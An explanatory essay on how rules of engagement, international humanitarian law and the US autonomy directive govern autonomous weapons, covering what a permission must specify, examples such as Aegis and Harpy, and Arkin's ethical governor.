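# Rules of engagement for autonomous weapons and AI agents, and the problem of self-authorised force

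## What are rules of engagement, and how can they govern a machine?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a competent authority that state when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. Governments and alliances issue them for wars, peacekeeping missions, evacuations and patrols at sea. They also cover actions other than shooting, such as how close a warship may sail to a foreign coast or whether troops may carry weapons inside a town. ROE developed around people, such as soldiers and pilots, who learn a rule and judge whether it fits the situation they face. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. No person judges whether the rule fits the situation before each attack, so it is not obvious how ROE can govern such a weapon.

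States generally classify the ROE they use in real operations, so public discussion relies on an unclassified model. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains a menu of numbered rules that any country can adapt by filling in blanks for the place, the weapon or the adversary. Its drafters, from the British, Canadian, Australian and US forces, spent three years testing the text in workshops and courses. The handbook is a teaching and drafting tool, not a set of orders issued by any state, but later writers on autonomous weapons use it as their point of reference.

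### Law, policy and operational need

ROE reflect law, policy and operational need, with law setting the outer limit. In an armed conflict, the main body of law is international humanitarian law (IHL), which military lawyers also call the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires forces to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including in the choice of weapon, and a warning where circumstances permit. IHL also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering, bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and forbids destruction that serves no legitimate military purpose.

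Within that limit, a government may be as strict as it likes. It can forbid any attack in which civilian harm is foreseeable, even harm that the law would tolerate, or order its forces to disable a target that they could lawfully destroy. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, gives a typical example in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) of a directive that forbids artillery to fire unless an observer can see the target. IHL does not require this, but a government may want it for political reasons or to keep civilian casualties below the legal threshold. A government cannot use policy to exceed the limit, however. Cole and colleagues write that ROE "must never permit targeting that is not consistent with" the law of armed conflict.

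ROE must also give a commander enough permission to carry out the task, so drafters compare the rules with the mission and ask for more permission where the rules fall short. In *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, one contributor objects that restrictive ROE modelled on policing are inconsistent with military necessity in an armed conflict. The objection is to how far policy tightens the rules and does not dispute the legal limits.

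### From the government to the operator

National authorities approve ROE, or the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations approves them with its members' agreement. Operations staff draft the rules with legal advisers, and the approved rules are issued with the operation order or in a separate message. At each level of the chain of command, a commander may restrict the use of a rule but may not let subordinates exceed it. If a rule is unclear or too narrow, the commander has to ask higher headquarters, and Cole and colleagues supply standard message formats for requesting, authorising and implementing a change. Soldiers usually carry a card with a simplified version of the rules. Some countries treat ROE as lawful commands and others treat them as guidance.

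A rule may be a standing permission ("units may fire warning shots"), a prohibition, or a retained rule, which reserves a power to a named level of command. A retained rule takes effect only when a commander at that level approves its use, and the approval can cover a single case or a stated period, area or mission. Under the Handbook, where the ROE do not mention an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. So if the ROE contain no permission to use force for the mission, units cannot conduct planned attacks, even on lawful targets.

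### Whom the rules allow forces to attack

ROE identify targets partly by status and partly by conduct. A government can declare a force hostile, for instance the armed forces of a named state. Its members may then be attacked because of their status, even if they are not threatening anyone, although the wounded, the surrendering, medical staff and chaplains remain protected. Other permissions depend on conduct. A hostile act is an attack, and hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, which commanders judge from capability and intention together. Aiming a weapon, moving within weapon-release range or illuminating a ship with radar may indicate hostile intent, but Cole and colleagues insist that no checklist is conclusive. Both terms belong mainly to the law of self-defence, which raises separate problems when no crew is aboard.

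Positive identification is the requirement to establish a target's identity to a stated standard before attacking. Rules of engagement can set that standard quite precisely. One model rule requires visual identification. Another lets the drafter require a certain number or combination of means from a list that includes thermal imaging, intercepted electronic signals, an aircraft's flight path, and "identification friend or foe", a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

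Air defence crews, who may have only seconds to act, also use a shorthand called weapons control status. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, air defence commanders use this status, among other tools, to manage a battle, and may delegate authority over it down to the tactical level.

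An invented rule shows how the parts fit together:

> Inside Zone A, units may attack military aircraft of State X, which the government has declared hostile. Weapons tight applies. Units must identify each aircraft by at least two of these means: visual sighting, intercepted electronic signals, track origin and behaviour. Only the area air defence commander may order weapons free.

Suppose an aircraft enters Zone A and does not answer the coded challenge. Silence is weak evidence, since an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also stay silent. Under weapons tight, the crew holds fire until two of the listed means indicate that the aircraft belongs to State X. If the commander orders weapons free, the crew may fire unless it recognises the aircraft as friendly. But it must still distinguish civil from military aircraft, because a change of control status does not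 change the law. If the aircraft turns on to an attack run, the crew may have grounds to fire in self-defence under any of the three control statuses.

### What the weapon can do, and what anyone has allowed

The standard vocabulary for machines comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system is one that needs no further action by an operator to select and engage targets after its activation. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but the set of all tanks of a given model does not. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can still be semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected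 target will be in view when the seeker switches on.

An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon that needs no approval to begin an engagement, but its operator can stop the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Boddens Hosang warns against overestimating this supervision, because once the weapon has fired, the operator cannot affect that shot and can only shut the system down to prevent further ones.

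These definitions cover whether a system can attack by itself, but not whether a given attack would be lawful or whether anyone has authorised it. People discussing autonomous weapons often confuse these three questions.

A warship's close-in gun can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. It can still do so when the ship is tied up in a friendly port, but the captain has no permission to switch on the automatic mode. An attack on a lorry carrying ammunition past a row of houses may be lawful if the expected civilian harm is not excessive, but still unauthorised if the rules of engagement forbid all foreseeable civilian harm. Conversely, a commander may have valid authority to strike an enemy column, but if the column has since surrendered, the strike would be unlawful.

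The model targeting checklist of Cole and colleagues separates authority from legality in the same way. The user first checks whether they have authority under ROE or orders. If they don't, they may not attack. If they do, they then ask whether the target contributes effectively to enemy military action, whether destroying it offers a definite advantage, and whether the civilian harm would be excessive. The last line permits the attack but requires the user to keep monitoring and to reassess if circumstances change.

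Official approval of a weapon can also be mistaken for authority to use it. Under the US directive, senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Their approval allows the forces to have the weapon, but permission to attack with it must come from elsewhere. A specification or video shows outsiders, at best, what a system can do. As the Turkish news outlet Anews pointed out in November 2026, public information does not always reveal how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

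### Whom the rules bind

The US directive requires people who authorise the use of, direct the use of, or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and applicable ROE. It does not order the weapon itself to obey ROE. NATO's definition, which Boddens Hosang quotes, likewise describes ROE as directives to "military forces (including individuals)".

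This is more than a drafting habit, because a person who receives an order can ask what it means, refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, and be punished for breaking it. Engineers can write part of a rule into software, such as a boundary on a map or the radar signature of a type of ship, but the software then contains somebody's reading of the rule, fixed beforehand. If the weapon fires outside the boundary, that is a malfunction or a person's mistake in setting it, not disobedience. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the same view of the legal duties in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. It says that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. Machines may carry out technical tasks along the way, but in the ICRC's view a human always makes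 the decision to launch.

ROE have always authorised attacks that nobody could specify in advance. A rule that permits attacks on the armed forces of State X doesn't specify which tank may be attacked, or when or where. A soldier following that rule makes a second decision by applying the rule and the law to a particular tank, at a particular moment, next to a particular farmhouse. An autonomous weapon attacks without that second human decision, so whoever activates it has to make both decisions at once, without knowing which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

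The ICRC concludes that users must assess, when they activate the weapon, the lawfulness of every strike it could make across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes during that time. It thinks this is feasible only under tight limits on such things as time, area and type of target.

The ICRC's argument depends partly on when an "attack" begins in law, and it acknowledges that views differ. One possibility is that the attack begins only when a person or object triggers the weapon. The ICRC prefers to treat each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation. It reasons that humans must make the legal assessments, and that by definition they can make them only before the weapon starts to select targets. It also cites the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. This is the position of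 an organisation campaigning for a new treaty, and states have not settled the question. Still, the practical burden looks much the same on either view, because where nobody supervises the weapon, activation is the last moment at which a person can judge anything. It remains unclear how a commander should make that judgment. *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), a monograph written from the point of view of field commanders, starts from the observation that there is international consensus that the targeting rules apply, but much less clarity about how to put them into practice under fire.

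### Rules for operators or rules for weapons

If the person who activates the weapon carries this burden, ROE written for soldiers may not give that person enough guidance. Boddens Hosang argues that the classic system can handle autonomous weapons, but that it may eventually need some customisation, moving from operator-oriented to weapon-specific ROE.

Classic ROE regulate what effects a force may cause and in what circumstances. They leave the operation of the weapon to training. He notes that even a directive banning unobserved artillery fire does not explain how the observer should contact the battery or how the gunners should aim. This works because trained people connect the rule to the weapon. Without a person at the final step, the rule has to govern more of the weapon's own behaviour. A weapon-specific rule would presumably name the system, its permitted operating mode, and the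 sensor readings that count as identification.

The Sanremo menu gives his optimism some support. It contains rules for particular weapons, including cluster munitions, naval mines and air-to-air missiles fired beyond visual range. Its rules for landmines are the most relevant, because the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons that the victim sets off, although the US directive excludes them from its scope. Cole and colleagues provide a series of landmine rules, with blanks for the area and the circumstances and separate treatment for mines that a person detonates by command. Drafters have therefore long been writing permissions for weapons that no one aims at a chosen target. The ICRC would add that militaries have used mines with far fewer restrictions than other such weapons, with unacceptable humanitarian consequences, so the ability to write rules for a weapon does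 not guarantee that it will be regulated well.

Other rules on the menu are harder to apply to a machine. The rule that demands visual identification extends "visual" to binoculars, telescopes and periscopes, so it was plainly written for a human observer. The menu lists electro-optical sensors separately, among the other means of identification. A drafter who wanted to permit a weapon that recognises vehicles by camera would therefore have to choose a different rule and decide, without guidance from the menu, how good the recognition must be.

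Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy is more confident still. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that ROE suit military AI because a government can write them for a single mission and change them as events develop. They could confine a system to a zone or a list of tasks, set time checks, and specify whether human control is direct, shared or supervisory. They could also state who may alter these settings and when an operator must refer a decision to a superior. This is a proposal, not evidence that any force has written such rules, and such evidence would be hard to find because real ROE are mostly secret.

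Experts at a November 2024 workshop, described in the Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?*, were more cautious. They used a fictional case to test whether the existing instruments could be turned into usable instructions. They agreed that ROE remain foundational but that AI's complexity and unpredictability may call for flexible, context-specific directives, according to the policy brief *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives*. Their position is closer to Boddens Hosang's than it may seem, because armed forces already issue tactical directives alongside ROE, some for particular weapon systems. It matters fairly little which document holds the detail, so long as it reaches the person who activates the weapon.

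Unpredictability is the more serious worry, and better drafting does not remove it. Boddens Hosang relied largely on sources from 2018 or earlier, and many of the systems he cites are defensive, such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile, which mostly target missiles and aircraft. A drafter can specify in advance what such a weapon may shoot at. It may be impossible to do this accurately for a system that keeps learning after activation. The ICRC holds that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and that using it amounts to firing blind. If that is right, IHL already forbids the weapon and no rule of engagement could permit it.

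## What must a permission for an autonomous weapon specify?

A commander can permit the use of a weapon that is predictable enough to use lawfully, but must settle the details before anyone activates it. A munition attacks whatever its sensors match, so anything the commander leaves vague will depend on how engineers and operators set up the munition.

An invented permission, for a munition that homes in on radar signals, might read:

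> The commander of Task Force North permits Battery 2 to launch one munition against air-surveillance radars of type R. The munition may search Box 4 from 02:00 to 02:40 and attack once. Military police must keep the coast road through Box 4 closed throughout. An operator must monitor the munition and be able to abort the attack. If the munition leaves Box 4, or has found no radar by 02:40, it must disarm itself and crash into the sea.

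The order names the person who grants the permission and specifies a target profile, an area, a start and end time and a number of attacks. It also sets a condition that must hold, a form of supervision and the events that end the permission. No treaty contains such a list for autonomous weapons. Most of the list follows the practical controls that Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) set out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. They tested these controls on fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that no single combination suits every situation.

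### Who grants it, and against what

The permission must name its grantor to show who authorised the attack. If the rules of engagement reserve attacks on radars to the task force commander, the battery commander may not launch on their own initiative, however good the target. The battery also needs the name to know whom to ask if the launch is late or the box turns out to be in the wrong place.

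Whoever writes the target profile makes most of the judgement about distinction. A sensor measures things like heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, but the legal test depends on an object's military role. Someone who writes "radars of type R" is judging in advance that everything in Box 4 that emits that radar's signal will be a lawful target when the munition finds it.

That judgement is safer for some objects than for others. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from those that become military objectives through their use, location or purpose. A hotel is a military objective by use while troops are living in it, and a civilian lorry requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is one only while it does so. A target profile built on the sound and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but one built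 on the utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive will also match trucks carrying fleeing civilians. For this reason the ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

Even then the profile can go out of date. If friendly troops capture the site and leave the radar running, it sends the same signal as before.

People are the hardest targets to write a permission for. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise a rifle to fire, and a wounded soldier gains legal protection within seconds. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

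A narrower profile reduces the risk of a wrong match, but one that is too narrow will miss a radar whose operators have altered its signal. Boulanin and colleagues also suggest no-strike lists, which mark schools, hospitals and other protected places on the weapon's map before launch. They warn that technical criteria alone are not enough, because the legal status of a person or object can change while its appearance stays the same. Two weapons with the same written profile may also behave quite differently in fog. The ICRC points out that the user needs to know how well the sensor works at night, in bad weather and against enemy countermeasures.

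### Where, when and how many times

A commander who sets an area limits the places that somebody has to check for civilians. The assessment of expected civilian harm is only as good as the knowledge of what is inside the boundary. Engineers can enforce the boundary by programming it into the weapon, or users can enforce it by fixing the weapon in place or steering it by remote control, leaving only the attack to the machine. According to the ICRC, many autonomous weapons now in service do not move. For a weapon on a ship, the drafter also has to say whether the area is a box on the chart or a circle around the vessel, because a circle moves with the ship, including into busy fishing grounds.

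The end time depends on a forecast of how long the commander's information will stay accurate. A road that is empty at two in the morning may be full of farm traffic at dawn. Boulanin and colleagues note that the results are generally less predictable when a weapon is more mobile and operates for longer, because it covers more ground and its surroundings have more time to change.

The start time matters for the same reason. "Forty minutes from launch" and "until 02:40" mean the same thing if the battery fires on schedule. If it fires two hours late, the first wording allows a search during a period that nobody has assessed.

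*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a SIPRI report that drew on a workshop of 27 legal experts, found that states disagree on how far in advance a user can or must make the required judgements. States do seem to agree that the answer depends on the weapon and the place. In practice, the commander therefore has to justify the interval each time.

A limit on the number of attacks matters for proportionality because the user of a weapon that can strike five times has to be satisfied that all five strikes are proportionate. The ICRC allows the user to consider several strikes together only if they belong to one operation. For example, if an air force sends loitering munitions, which circle while they search for a target, against an enemy air-defence system's radars, it may judge the value of destroying each radar in light of the whole attack on that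 system.

The number also limits the damage a fault can do, because a munition with one warhead can carry out only one mistaken strike. States have used numerical limits before. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban on conditions that include having fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target object.

### Conditions, supervision and what ends the permission

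An attack depends on some facts that the weapon cannot sense. One is that the coast road is closed, and others might be that a ceasefire has not begun or that no friendly aircraft are in the area. By writing these facts down as conditions, the commander makes clear that the earlier judgement depended on them.

Armed forces often create the conditions themselves. They can declare exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and put up fences and warning signs on land. Boulanin and colleagues report that they already do this around sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and autonomous air-defence systems. These measures do not relieve the user of the legal duties, since a fishing boat that strays into an exclusion zone is still a civilian boat.

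A condition is also useful only if someone checks it and can act when it fails. If the police reopen the road at 02:15 and nobody tells the operator, the munition will keep searching.

Supervision serves the duty to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A permission that merely calls for "human supervision" says very little about this. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, which they adapt from earlier work by Daniele Amoroso and others:

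1. The user considers a target before each use of force.
2. The system offers a list of targets and the user chooses.
3. The system selects a target and the user must approve it.
4. The system selects and attacks unless the user vetoes.

The fourth describes an autonomous weapon. The second and third may also amount to one if the user approves whatever the machine proposes without examining it. Time matters as much as the formal arrangement. The delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and people tend to be worse at watching a system than at controlling it. A useful permission would therefore specify what the supervisor must be able to see, how much warning they get before a strike, and perhaps how long one person may stay on watch.

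The ICRC adds that a commander cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene. If another available weapon would allow a human to intervene, the law may require the commander to use it. Boulanin and colleagues accept that real-time supervision may be unnecessary in some narrow cases, when the weapon attacks only objects and other controls make the user certain enough that no protected person or object is at risk.

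A permission has to name the weapon's mode of operation as well as its model, because the same machine can run under quite different permissions. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can find and track targets and has been marketed as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who watches and can intervene. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites an interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision to attack.

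Finally, the permission must specify when it ends and what the weapon does then. It may end at a set time, when the weapon has used its last munition, when an operator sends an abort order, or when the weapon malfunctions or crosses its boundary. Boulanin and colleagues describe fail-safe functions that make the weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a chosen area. Which of these is safest depends on the weapon. A munition that destroys itself over a town may hurt people below, and a ship's defensive gun that stops leaves the crew exposed.

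The ICRC wants any weapon that its users cannot deactivate to carry a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it. The mechanism should have a backup that switches off the autonomous function once that function no longer serves its military purpose. States had already agreed in 1907 that certain automatic contact mines at sea must become harmless once their users lose control of them.

### Time and area in the US directive

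The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) makes part of this list a design requirement. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a system will complete its engagements within a period, an area and other relevant constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A system that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The requirement covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, officials must also check that the design meets it before formal development begins.

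Under this wording, a system that reaches 02:40 without finding its radar can either contact an operator or stop. It cannot extend its own time limit, so if it cannot reach an operator, it must stop.

The directive sets no maximum time or area. If a commander intended a weapon to search a whole province for a week, a weapon that kept to those limits would meet this particular requirement. Whether such a permission was lawful or sensible would depend on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the directive's general demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The clause also does not mention the number of attacks, although that could count among the "other relevant" constraints.

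The test also depends on what people intended, which may be hard to establish afterwards if they wrote little down. Suppose a munition attacks a radar just beyond a river. The battery says it always meant the river to be the boundary, but the box in the order extends past it. The munition has followed its settings but attacked a target its operators did not want attacked. The directive calls this an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to be targets. The term also covers unacceptable collateral damage that goes beyond the law of war, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent.

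The directive's definition of failure says that designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. Designers do not have to reach the lowest possible risk, since that would mean a weapon that never fires.

These provisions may change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days and to review it every year. A week later, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, expressing concern about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would limit those risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

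### Permission as a setting: Aegis, Phalanx and Harpy

Armed forces have been turning permissions into machine settings for decades. The US Navy's Aegis combat system connects a warship's radars to its missiles. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a last defence against missiles that get through. With both, the crew chooses a mode. In some modes, a person decides whether to fire. In others, the system fires at any radar contact that meets criteria the crew has set beforehand, such as speed and direction of approach.

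Most elements of a permission have a counterpart in a weapon's automatic mode. The preset criteria act as the target profile. The weapon's range sets the outer limit of the area, and the permission lasts as long as the automatic mode stays on. The number of attacks depends on the ammunition, and the crew supervises the weapon and can stop it.

This works fairly well at sea because few harmless things fly very fast and straight at a warship. The profile describes behaviour that is itself threatening, so it matters less that the system can't identify the object exactly. The crew also has other sensors and some knowledge of what is around the ship, and can change the mode when the situation changes. The same settings would be much less safe near an airport.

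The settings do not record the authority behind them, such as whether the captain meant the order for automatic mode to end when the ship left the strait.

The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, depends more heavily on what its users know before launch. It is a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds a match. Its permission consists mainly of a radar-emitter profile and a search area. Its fuel limits how long it can search, and it can attack only once because it has a single warhead. According to Just Security, it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, since no operator picks the individual radar.

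A military radar is a fairly good target for a weapon like the Harpy, because it is military by nature and emits a distinctive signal. But the signal doesn't show who is standing beside the antenna. Unlike a ship's crew, who can look at the sea around them, the people who launch a Harpy have to rely on intelligence about a place they may not be able to see, and that intelligence gets older as the munition circles.

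### How the limits change the expected number of mistakes

A rough calculation shows why time and area matter so much. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a munition searching for military radars comes across 6 non-military emitters an hour, such as weather radars and the navigation sets of civilian ships. Its software wrongly matches 2% of them to the target profile. The expected number of wrong attacks is the number of such emitters per hour, times the share wrongly matched, times the hours of searching. For a 40-minute search:

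6 × 0.02 × 40/60 = 0.08

Now double both the time and the area. If the emitters are evenly spread and the munition can detect signals from the whole area, it comes across 12 an hour instead of 6:

12 × 0.02 × 80/60 = 0.32

Each change doubles the risk, so together they quadruple it. Over a hundred launches, the commander should expect about 8 wrong attacks under the tighter permission and 32 under the looser one.

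These figures assume that the weapon could attack every time it made a wrong match, but a munition with one warhead can strike only once. If the errors are independent, its chance of making a wrong attack is about 7.7% in the first case and 27% in the second, and lower if it might find a real radar first. Limiting the number of attacks therefore also reduces wrong attacks somewhat, though the effect would be greatest for a weapon that carries many munitions.

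The calculation is useful for comparing two permissions, but it is a poor guide to how many mistakes will happen, because errors tend to cluster. A rate of 2% may mean that one emitter in fifty is a type the software always gets wrong, such as a certain harbour radar, rather than that every emitter has the same small chance of a wrong match. If all the emitters in Box 4 are of that type, the expected number of wrong matches in 40 minutes is 4 instead of 0.08. Sending several munitions with the same software would repeat the error. A commander could not have learned this from the average rate on a test range, but one who knew which emitters caused the trouble could have drawn the box to exclude the harbour.

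The 2% rate presumably comes from trials, and an enemy has reason to make the real rate worse by using decoys. It can copy the signal of a military radar and place the transmitter next to a clinic. The munition would then match the signal correctly, but the source would be a decoy. The ICRC expects users to understand how the weapon reacts to such spoofing before they activate it.

The arithmetic also covers only attacks on the wrong emitter. Suppose the munition finds a real military radar, but a group of families has stopped beside it for the night since the launch. Attacking the radar would not count as an error, but it may cause civilian harm far out of proportion to the radar's value, and the commander's assessment at 02:00 will not have included those families.

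Even with a perfect estimate, the commander would still have to decide whether to launch. The ICRC regards an attack as indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against, for example, troop carriers when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It is a matter of judgement whether a figure of 0.08 amounts to a reasonable expectation, and what counts as an acceptable level under the US directive. Requiring the number at least means that someone has to state how often the weapon goes wrong and where that estimate came from.

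### One target or a class of targets?

International humanitarian law requires attacks to be directed at "a specific military objective". Lawyers disagree about what "specific" means when a weapon works from a target profile. Bruun and colleagues report that some experts and states read the word as allowing a class of targets, while others hold that with autonomous weapons it must mean one particular target.

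The argument for permitting attacks on a class of targets starts from ordinary rules of engagement, which already permit attacks on a whole enemy force. If every object that fits the profile inside the area is a lawful target, it may not matter much in law which one the weapon finds. If a commander literally had to choose each target, nearly every autonomous weapon would be ruled out, including defensive ones that states have used for years with little objection. A commander could hardly use an automatic gun to defend a ship, for example, because missiles arrive too quickly to be chosen one by one.

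But the comparison with ordinary rules of engagement leaves out the soldier's second decision, whether to fire on a particular target. That is when a person notices the white flag or the ambulance parked alongside. Even if a class of targets is generally lawful to attack, a particular target in that class may not be at that moment.

The ICRC's own position lies between the two. It accepts that a weapon may search for a type of target, rather than one object picked out by the user, provided that the type is military by nature and that limits on time, area and scale let the user foresee and limit the effects of any strike. It rejects sweeping advance classification for everything else, because the user would no longer be checking whether each target still qualified. This seems the most workable of the three positions. It allows the ship's gun and a tightly limited search for radars, and it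 explains why "any truck in the province" would be unacceptable even if most of the trucks belonged to the enemy. But it provides no measure of how tight the limits must be.

The US directive's distinction between a particular tank formation and a whole type of tank is meant to determine whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous. It does not forbid a commander from using an autonomous weapon against a type of tank, so the directive cannot settle the legal argument about specificity.

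Even the directive's narrower category has unclear limits. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within the original search area, because the commander selected a group that no longer exists as such.

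A drafter could address this case in advance by specifying that the permission ends if the formation breaks up, or that it extends to any tank the drones have tracked continuously since it was part of the group. The second version is more useful to the brigade. The first requires the drones to detect that a formation has broken up, and the second requires them to identify the tank under the trees as one they were following.

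## Can a machine apply the rules of engagement itself?

If nobody is watching the drones when the tank formation scatters, the drones' software has to work out whether the permission still holds. Some engineers want to extend this kind of check to every attack. In their designs, the machine checks each attack against the law and the ROE beforehand, and holds fire if the attack fails. The best-known design is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology. According to a survey of the field, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit this group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

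### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's group described a prototype of an "ethical governor" in 2009, named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. The ethical governor is a separate module between the software that controls a robot's behaviour and the hardware that releases its weapons. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor can allow it, change how the robot carries it out, or block it.

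Before a mission, people write the rules as constraints, each of which forbids or requires an action. A constraint has a plain description, a note of the law or ROE behind it, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition that a computer can evaluate. Constraints from the ROE apply to one mission, while those from the law of war stay in the system between missions and can be changed only with two-key permission.

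The governor then handles a proposed attack in five steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
2. It blocks the attack if the recognition software is not certain enough what the target is. People set the required level of certainty before the mission.
3. It evaluates every active prohibition and blocks the attack if even one applies.
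4. It looks for an active obligation that applies, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and blocks the attack if it finds none.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings, and blocks the attack if the harm is still too great.

To judge whether the expected harm is too great, the governor uses a table that compares it with a "military necessity" score from 1 to 5. A target with a score of 1 justifies no collateral damage, a 2 allows a low level, and a 5 allows a high level. The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force and somebody has assumed responsibility for it. If the governor blocks an attack, it reports which constraint caused the block, so that the operator or the planning software can try something else.

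Ordinary ROE mostly permit units to attack, but the governor releases a weapon only if somebody has written a rule that requires the robot to attack. Communications of the ACM calls this a "human-generated obligation". This default is safe because the robot will not fire if a drafter forgets to write a rule. But a drafter who wants the robot to act on a typical rule of engagement has to change "may" to "must", which removes the freedom a soldier has to let a lawful target go.

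### What Arkin's group demonstrated

The group tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. A simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs over two kill zones, the only areas where it was allowed to attack. The researchers set its control software to attack every enemy target it recognised, so that only the governor could restrain it.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, which the drone was prohibited from attacking. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected a release point from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital, and selected one that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

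These runs show that the logic works if its inputs are correct. Arkin's group acknowledged that they had assumed, not demonstrated, that machines could tell targets apart accurately and measure their own uncertainty. The weapon data and the harm table were also hypothetical.

The scenarios also show how a rule can change when somebody encodes it. The law of war forbids attacks on cultural property and on hospitals. For cultural property, the researchers programmed a prohibition that applied whenever the target was near a landmark, so the governor blocked an attack on soldiers that the law might have allowed. For the hospital, the governor checked only whether the blast would damage the building, even though the convoy was nearby. Either test may be sensible, but a commander who read only the plain descriptions of these similar rules would not know that a programmer had chosen different tests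 for them.

### Formal languages and language models

Arkin later adapted the governor to healthcare, where it monitored conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robots that handle objects. It combines a learned prediction of risk with explicit rules.

Military researchers have mostly worked on the language people use to write the rules. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check a robot's whole mission plan before launch instead of checking each shot. The plan is a flow chart of goals, and the robot can leave a goal because it has succeeded, has failed, or is about to break a constraint. A reasoning program searches the chart for any route on which the robot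 would break a constraint. A constraint can require the robot to consult a human commander before using lethal force.

The proof relies on a property called "canIdentify", which records that a particular vehicle can recognise an imminent breach. The proof still succeeds if someone enters this property for a vehicle that cannot recognise a hospital. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the robot can interpret its situation well enough.

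Brutzman and colleagues use OWL, a standard language for describing concepts and their relations. OWL treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false, so a list of three hospitals does not imply that there is no fourth. This is realistic, but it makes it harder to prove that a strike will hit no hospital.

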